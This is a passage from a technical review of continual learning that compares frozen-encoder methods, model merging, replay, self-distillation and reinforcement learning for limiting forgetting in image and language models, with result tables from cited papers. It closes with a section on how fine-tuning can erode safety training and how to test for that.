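| (4, 3) | 4 | 10 | 2 | Cat | Horse |

The classifier now gets the second image wrong only because the horses added another possible answer.

*A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares this classifier with more elaborate methods. Every method started from the same transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives final accuracy in percent. CORe50 contains 50 objects filmed in different settings. The third benchmark combines five image datasets, including digits, clothing and house numbers.

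| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50 | Five datasets | Split ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 83.7 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 55.6 |
| L2P, no buffer | 83.8 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 47.0 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 35.0 |
| Experience replay | 82.5 | 80.1 | 84.3 | 65.2 |
| Joint training | 90.9 | – | 93.9 | 79.1 |

On Split CIFAR-100, class means came within 0.2 points of L2P and beat replay with 50 stored images per class. L2P's high score there is weak evidence for its prompts, since the encoder could do almost as well without them. The prompts helped more on ImageNet-R, where L2P scored 6 points above class means but 17.5 points below joint training.

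As in Lesort and colleagues' experiment, freezing the encoder didn't keep a head trained in sequence from forgetting. Janson and colleagues trained an ordinary linear head on one CIFAR-100 task after another with the same frozen features, and it reached only 17.7% accuracy.

### Results from 2026

A mean records where a class lies but not how widely its examples spread. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also stores each class's scatter, the sum of (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over its feature vectors z, where μ is their mean. The two cats above differ only in their first feature, so their scatter shows no variation in the second. TAP corrects such poor estimates by mixing each class's spread with an average over all classes.

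A new class changes that average, which can shift the boundaries between old classes, but it leaves their stored means and scatters unchanged. Like WiMoT's covariance matrices, the scatters take up far more space than the means. TAP uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with text, and combines the image statistics with descriptions of each class. Across nine datasets, TAP had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared.

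Strong results on photographs may not carry over to other data. In *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?*, Gao (2026) tested nine methods on five frozen protein encoders, with the same settings throughout. The table gives results in percent for classifying enzymes into 4,788 classes. FeCAM uses class means and covariances, and RanPAC fits a linear classifier to a random expansion of the features. The first three columns of results are for ESM2-650M, an encoder of protein sequences, and the last is for GearNet-Edge, which encodes protein structures.

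| Method | Accuracy | Forgetting | Accuracy right after learning | Accuracy with GearNet-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 25.4 | 85.1 | 98.4 | 8.6 |
| Replay | 58.2 | 47.5 | 98.2 | 25.7 |
| FeCAM | 55.8 | 3.4 | 58.7 | 37.7 |
| EASE | 60.0 | 8.0 | 66.9 | 44.7 |
| RanPAC | 82.2 | 7.3 | 88.5 | 26.1 |
| Joint training | 99.5 | – | – | 68.4 |

RanPAC was the best continual method with the first encoder but fell well behind EASE with the second. FeCAM forgot least with ESM2-650M, mainly because it never learned the classes well. Tuning each method for each encoder might narrow these differences, but someone choosing a method for a new kind of data should test several on the encoder they plan to use.

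### Has the encoder already seen the test classes?

An encoder pre-trained on millions of photographs has probably seen cats and trucks before they appear as new classes in a benchmark. A high score may then come mostly from pre-training rather than from the continual learning method. Hess and colleagues describe learning with a frozen encoder as incremental memorisation of prototypes. Such a method doesn't learn features, so it doesn't discover ones that old and new data share.

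An extreme case is to use CLIP without any training on the tasks. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) does this by comparing images with text descriptions of the classes, and this method outperforms the leading continual learning methods of the time. The paper acknowledges that CLIP may have seen some of the test classes during pre-training.

This overlap can help users. If a shop wants to identify common products, an encoder that can already recognise them is a sensible choice. The overlap becomes a problem when a paper uses the result to claim that its method can learn new things without forgetting.

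Harder images only partly solve the problem. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) includes ImageNet-A and ObjectNet because they are difficult for pre-trained models. But the classes in ImageNet-A come from ImageNet, so its images test robustness to unusual photographs of familiar classes more than the learning of new ones.

Removing the overlap from the pre-training data is more convincing. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Kim and other researchers removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they resembled classes in CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet, then pre-trained a network on the other 611 and released it. The 2025 paper used the list of removed classes to check that its gains didn't depend on the overlap.

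Janson and colleagues ask for benchmarks that are challenging and differ from the pre-training data. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, also raise concerns about unfair comparisons between methods. A fair test should therefore meet these conditions:

- The test classes, and close equivalents under other names, are absent from the pre-training data. If the developer hasn't disclosed that data, the test uses material collected after the encoder's release or from a field it is unlikely to cover.
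- All methods start from the same encoder.
- The results include class means on the untouched encoder, so that readers can see what continual training added.
- The results also include joint training with an unfrozen encoder, to show how much the restrictions cost.

### Encoders trained without labels

Separate columns work less well when the encoder has to learn from unlabelled data. Madaan and colleagues trained progressive networks on their three split datasets. The table compares the nearest-neighbour accuracy of these networks, in percent, with that of naive training.

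| Training | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, naive | 90.1 | 75.4 | 71.1 |
| SimSiam, progressive | 90.9 | 66.6 | 62.2 |
| Barlow Twins, naive | 87.7 | 72.0 | 66.3 |
| Barlow Twins, progressive | 87.5 | 57.9 | 48.7 |
| With labels, naive | 82.9 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| With labels, progressive | 82.7 | 66.1 | 64.4 |

On the two longer sequences, progressive networks improved results with labels but worsened them without labels. Madaan and colleagues say that the side connections don't supply enough useful features for the current task. The amount of data may also matter, because a new column starts from random weights and has only 2,500 CIFAR-100 images to learn from, while naive training keeps improving one encoder over all 20 tasks. Encoders trained without labels forget relatively little, so protecting them completely may do more harm than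 good.

In their survey, Masip and colleagues describe two less rigid designs. Branch-Tuning freezes the existing layers, trains a temporary branch beside them, and then folds the branch into the network. For a linear layer with weights W and a branch with weights B, the two can be merged because Wx + Bx = (W + B)x. The network stays the same size, but the layer's old outputs change by Bx, so retention is no longer exact. The other method, PTLF, progressively freezes layers whose features are strongly correlated across tasks, which reduces forgetting and computation. Masip and colleagues don't compare either method directly with progressive networks.

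### Averaging old and new weights

Model merging lets training change all the weights and then moves them part of the way back:

θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

In the two-weight model, the old weights are (1, 1) and naive training on B gives (0, 1). With α = 0.5, the merged weights are (0.5, 1), which predict 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The combined loss falls from 1 to 0.5, but no choice of α reaches (0, 2), because w₂ is 1 in both models. Merging can also fail in a deep network if the loss is high between the two sets of weights.

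The evidence at larger scale comes mainly from models that match images with text. Masip and colleagues review three studies:

- In TiC-CLIP, merging each new model with the previous result gave limited gains compared with replay.
- In FoMo-in-Flux, merging combined with replay performed best of the methods tested. It accumulated new knowledge while leaving performance on unrelated tasks unchanged or better, especially over shorter sequences.
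- TIME found that a running average of the weights gave the best balance between old and new knowledge. The exact merging rule mattered little, and the approach worked across different model sizes, compute budgets and sequence lengths.

FoMo-in-Flux also found that training only selected weights preserved old abilities well but added little new knowledge. Low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change, gave a better balance but still added less new knowledge than merging with replay.

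Merging needs only one old copy of the weights and very little computation. However, choosing α can be a hidden way of revisiting earlier tasks. TiC-CLIP, for example, tuned its merging coefficients to preserve performance on those tasks.

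## Applying the choices to language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its softmax head has one output for each token in the vocabulary instead of one for each class. In continued pre-training, the model keeps learning from plain text, such as recent web pages or text in a new language. Each token is the target for the tokens before it, so the datasets form a sequence that needs no labelling. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with example answers, so the datasets for successive tasks form a labelled sequence.

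Both setups are closest to domain-incremental learning. Every task uses the same vocabulary, so no new classes appear, but later training can change the model's outputs in situations it used to handle well. The request often indicates the task, but the network has no mechanism that separates the tasks.

A model's developer has the pre-training data and can replay it. Someone who downloads open weights usually can't, although they can replay their own earlier fine-tuning data. Jiang and colleagues describe a chain in which developers update general models, other organisations adapt these to an industry, and product teams adapt them again. When the developer releases a new version, everyone further down the chain must either keep the old version or repeat their training on the new one.

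### Continued pre-training when the old text is available

Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during pre-training, often to a tenth of its peak. A finished model learns new text slowly if training resumes at that low rate. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore studied re-warming, which raises the learning rate again, in a model with 410 million weights. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues combined re-warming with a second gradual decrease in the learning rate and replay.

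One study trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then on either German web text or SlimPajama, a newer English collection. Keeping the learning rate at the low value reached at the end of the first stage caused the least forgetting. Re-warming the rate (raising it again) and then lowering it gave much better results on the new text. A higher peak rate increased both learning of the new text and forgetting of the old.

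Replayed text took the place of new text, so the total number of tokens stayed the same. The table shows results for a model with 405 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens in the German stage.

| Share of Pile text in the German stage | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
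| Joint training from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 |

The loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the German stage and 3.56 after it without replay. The probability that the model typically gave the correct next token therefore fell from about 11% to about 3%. Replaying 1% removed about half of the increase in loss, and replaying 25% removed almost nine-tenths. With 25% replay, the average of the Pile and German losses matched that of joint training. The update used 200 billion tokens, while joint training from scratch used 500 billion.

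Moving to SlimPajama caused much less forgetting. The loss on the Pile rose to 2.44 without replay and 2.23 with 5% replay. In a model with 10 billion weights, the loss rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay and to 1.79 with 5% replay. The right share of replay therefore depends on how different the new text is. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 30% replay when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding.

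Re-warming the learning rate can itself cause forgetting, so Ibrahim and colleagues also propose schedules that keep the rate constant across datasets and lower it only when someone needs a finished model. They got poor results when they trained on SlimPajama one subject area at a time, and they recommend mixing the areas if possible.

### How much old text does fine-tuning need?

Fine-tuning usually involves far less new data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text. They used 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text and mixed in pre-training text as up to 5% of the training data. They took each result from the point where the loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest.

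They fitted a formula for the rise in the pre-training loss:

rise = A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp) N)ᵅ + E

D is the number of new tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of pre-training text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. The rise grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. The constant B measures how much the old text helps, and is 9,135 for mathematics problems but only 287 for Wikipedia. With 30 million new tokens, the fitted constants give these values:

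| New text | Weights | Rise without old text | Rise with 1% old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 41 million | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Adding 1% old text makes the biggest difference when a small model learns text unlike its pre-training data. Some forgetting remains in every row because of the constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than the one at which pre-training ended. Adding the old text barely changed the loss on the new text.

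The 1% replay recommendation doesn't carry over to continued pre-training at the scale Ibrahim and colleagues studied. Their German stage had more than 6,000 times as many tokens as the largest fine-tuning set, and 1% replay left the loss on the Pile 0.66 above its starting point. In one of Bethune and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, 1% replay used only about 600,000 tokens of old text, but longer runs with too little old text repeated it so often that the model overfitted to it.

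### When replay also improves the new task

Replaying old text can also help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of a target subject. They measured only the loss on the target, so their results do not show whether replay reduces forgetting.

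With the best replay share, fine-tuning did as well as it would have without replay on 1.87 times as many target tokens for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. For instruction following, matching that result without replay would have taken about 7.5 million tokens. Replay stopped helping with code when the model had already seen 75% of the target data during pre-training. Kotha and Liang suggest that general text slightly reduces instability at the start of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit to a few noisy examples.

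They also tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights, using public datasets in place of Meta's unreleased training data. Accuracy on a web-navigation task was 32.9% without replay, and adding general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%. When the model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, adding web text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%.

These gains come from adding old text to all of the target data, which takes more training steps. Replacing new examples with old ones can have the opposite effect. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 256 medical examples, and it gained 1.17 points on medical questions. The gain fell to 0.98 when stored examples of other tasks replaced 59 of the medical examples, and to 0.49 when the model generated the replay answers itself. A team with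 few target examples should therefore keep them all and accept the extra training steps.

### Replaying text that the model writes itself

Someone with only the weights can use the model as its own generator. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, let it generate text, and then minimise

L = L_new + λ L_replay

The best version of the replay term compares the next-token probabilities of the frozen copy, p_old, with those of the current model, p_new. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

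KL(p_old ‖ p_new) = Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If the old model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08. It is zero when the probabilities match. This is distillation on generated inputs, similar to the two-weight model, where distilling on A's own input led to the joint solution.

In a small test, a model with 2 million weights learned, one after another, to add, reverse, sort and add modulo 1,000. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. Replaying generated examples prevented any forgetting. A larger model, with 205 million weights, trained on 30 billion tokens of general text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With the KL penalty, using the model's own samples limited forgetting about as well as using real pre-training text.

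Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a document, and it generated text resembling its pre-training data, such as article openings and computer code. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science benchmarks, whether they used this text or the public pre-training data of another model, OLMo 3.

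The choice of loss mattered more than the source of the text. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training forced the model to learn another new distribution, while the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its old predictions. This favours distilling from the old model when replaying public data in place of unknown pre-training data.

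Self-generated replay doesn't help much if the model has no room for more knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. With the KL penalty, the first could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve only by losing some of its English. This matters for small models that developers train for a long time to make them cheap to run.

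Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning also reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more steps. Below a certain rate, further reductions add steps without reducing forgetting. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate without much forgetting.

Samples from one model may miss some of its abilities, so Cho and colleagues tested whether replay protects tasks that it doesn't cover. They gave Qwen3 models descriptions of four old tasks, let a frozen copy write questions and answers, and measured accuracy on four other tasks. After the model with 4 billion weights learned to classify opinions in Chinese text, the four other tasks changed as follows:

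| Replay during fine-tuning | Average change on tasks outside the replay set |
|---|---|
| None | −4.3 points |
| One old task | −4.0 points |
| Real examples of four old tasks | +0.9 points |
| Generated examples of four old tasks | +1.1 points |

The gain on the new task was nearly the same in every row, about 28 points. Covering several tasks therefore mattered more than using real examples. Letting the model choose which tasks to replay, given information about the new one, worked better than random choice in a model with 4 billion weights but not in two smaller models.

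These experiments cover at most a few updates, so they don't show whether errors build up over a long sequence, as they do in other generative replay. The generated text may also contain memorised records.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. Fine-tuning with LoRA takes fewer computing resources, and users often expect it to reduce forgetting as well.

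Like other task-specific modules, a separate LoRA adapter for each task prevents forgetting, but only if the system can match each input to its task. A single adapter updated on each task in turn loses this protection.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA for all the continual learning methods they compared in *FOREVER*, so their results show how much forgetting can remain with LoRA. The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B on five text-classification tasks and on 15 varied tasks that require written answers. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and the replay methods kept 2% of them.

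| Method | Five tasks: final score | Five tasks: backward transfer | 15 tasks: final score | 15 tasks: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 47.2 | −12.6 | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 | −10.3 | 32.9 | −18.6 |
| O-LoRA | 59.4 | −7.9 | 23.7 | −17.5 |
| Simple replay | 65.8 | −8.0 | 34.6 | −14.1 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | −4.7 | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | – | 48.2 | – |

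O-LoRA keeps the low-rank updates of different tasks orthogonal. Simple replay with only about 20 stored examples per task outperformed both O-LoRA and elastic weight consolidation. FOREVER also replays stored examples, but it schedules replay according to how far the weights have moved and adds a penalty on weight changes. The comparison doesn't show how much of FOREVER's advantage comes from the penalty.

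In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used the same low learning rate for every method, so LoRA might have done better with more tuning. Joshi and colleagues found a 9-point difference in retention between two settings of one method, which is a reason not to generalize about LoRA from a single setting. A user who chooses LoRA to save memory should still measure forgetting.

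### Self-distillation from example answers

Example answers written by people or by another model can differ greatly from what the model would write itself. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate them word for word, including details of style that have nothing to do with the task. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the examples in a different way:

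1. Give the model a request and let it write its own answer.
2. Give a second copy, the teacher, the same request together with the example answer.
3. Compute the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token of the model's own answer.
4. Train the model, which doesn't see the example, to match those probabilities.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the model's. The method needs no old data or separate scoring system, but it works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems without the example and all of them with it. With the example, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same examples by supervised fine-tuning.

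Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once training moved on to the next. Self-distillation also produced the best scores on the new tasks, so learning less can't explain the low forgetting.

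Training on the model's own answers was important. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on the same teacher's answers instead, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with the full method.

The benefit of self-distillation grew with model size. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better in one with 7 billion and 7 points better in one with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also did not work well for teaching a model a very different way of answering, such as writing out its reasoning for the first time, and models still lost some of their older abilities.

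The method can also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model hadn't seen. After self-distillation, the model gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs and 9% after continued pre-training on the articles. A system that looked up the right article each time reached 91% without changing any weights. For facts that change often, looking them up may therefore be a simpler way to avoid forgetting.

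### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Like self-distillation, it trains on the model's own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, training a separate copy of a model with 3 billion weights on each task. They tried dozens of settings and compared how well each method preserved old abilities at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left accuracy on six general benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

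Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. They illustrate this with a small network that must respond to an image of an even digit by naming any even digit. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.15 to "2", 0.05 to "0" and 0.2 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd answers and scale up the others to 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If supervised fine-tuning uses the label "0", it must raise the probability of "0" from 0.05 to nearly 1. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and about 3.0 for supervised fine-tuning.

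Across methods and settings, the shift in output probabilities on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when each change was scaled by that weight's importance to the old task. This agrees with the two-weight model, where a large weight change could be harmless.

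Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, supervised training of the small network on labels chosen to minimise the shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, on chemistry, a model trained only on its own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning, which also uses wrong answers. A model whose training used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether training includes wrong ones.

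In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer sequences. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, on one task after another: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models did poorly, to reduce the chance that pre-training had already covered the tasks.

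| | *RL's Razor* | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks per model | One | Five in sequence |
| Language model size | 3 billion weights | 2, 4 and 8 billion weights |
| Old abilities tested | General benchmarks | Earlier tasks in the sequence and general benchmarks |
| Main measure | Old accuracy at equal success on the new task | Accuracy right after each task and at the end |
| Forgetting with reinforcement learning | Very little | Substantial |
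| Forgetting with supervised fine-tuning | More | More |

The next table gives average accuracy in percent for the model with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, and Luo and colleagues developed CPO.

| Method | Five tasks, right after learning each | Five tasks, at the end | General benchmarks, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
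| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

The averages include the last task, which the model could not have forgotten because no training followed it. On the first four tasks alone, scores fell by an average of 28 points with supervised fine-tuning, 14 with GRPO, 18 with GSPO and 3 with CPO. The model also learned slightly less with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, which could account for a little of the lower forgetting. With GSPO, it learned more than with supervised fine-tuning and still forgot less.

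The two papers therefore agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and disagree mainly about whether the remaining loss is small. The larger losses in the second paper probably have several causes. Five updates can add up to a larger change than one, and unfamiliar tasks require a larger change each time. Skills that a model has just learned may also be easier to lose than abilities it practised throughout pre-training. But the losses weren't limited to new skills, since scores on the general benchmarks also fell, from 59.5% before training to 53.1% with GRPO. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

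Luo and colleagues also dispute what to measure. They prove an upper limit on forgetting that depends on the KL divergence on the old tasks, and argue that the divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. The two-weight model supports their argument. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 1) or to (0, 2) changes B's prediction from 1 to 0, but only the first move damages A. Someone without old data can still use the divergence on the new task as a warning sign, but it can't guarantee retention.

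Some reinforcement learning methods penalize the shift on the new task. Luo and colleagues report that this penalty reduced learning without consistently improving final accuracy, although it raised GRPO's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% in the model with 4 billion weights. The result is consistent with *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning kept the shift small without such a penalty.

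CPO needs no examples from earlier tasks. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Penalising squared changes instead of absolute ones gave 57.4%, a result Luo and colleagues attribute to many small changes adding up.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

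A language model can fail an old test while its weights still hold the knowledge, just as an image network can fail because its head no longer fits its features. For example, a model trained on tool commands might answer a history question with a command. Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that many drops in performance are like this. They suggest that the first training steps on a new task can disrupt how the model applies its knowledge to an old task without erasing that knowledge. In their experiments, freezing the lower layers reduced these drops.

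In a possible example, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out its reasoning, on medical answers without any reasoning. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became 29% shorter. With self-distillation, responses stayed closer to their original length and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The model may have lost its habit of reasoning at length more than its medical knowledge, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

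To tell whether a model has lost knowledge or just fails to use it, an evaluator can ask the same questions in several formats or put a few worked examples in the prompt. If accuracy recovers without a change to the weights, the model still had the knowledge. Recovery after brief retraining is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the answers again. Testing it on old questions that the retraining didn't cover reduces this problem.

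Average accuracy can also hide losses. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on four old tasks rose by 0.05 points after fine-tuning, but 3.56% of the answers had changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count these changes separately because remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another.

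Some of the changes may be due to chance. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions on a four-choice test and guesses the rest. It gets another 10% right by chance. If fine-tuning only changes its guesses at random, 7.5% of the answers go from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right, although the model has lost no knowledge. Harmon and colleagues therefore adjust their counts for guessing. They found moderate forgetting after continued pre-training on specialised subjects, and low to moderate forgetting when base models received supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Merging the old and new weights didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

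### Loss of safety training

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. Marek and colleagues list safety behaviour among the things a model can forget. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* found that models forgot more of their safety tuning when they later trained on other tasks than they forgot of those tasks when safety tuning came second. Marek and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and the two papers by Shenfeld and colleagues measure old abilities mostly with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. Self-generated replay could also miss refusals, because text that the model generates from a blank document resembles pre-training data and may contain few conversations in which it refuses a request. A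 user can add harmful requests to the replay set and distil the original model's refusals, but should hold back other harmful requests to test the model before and after every update. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones.
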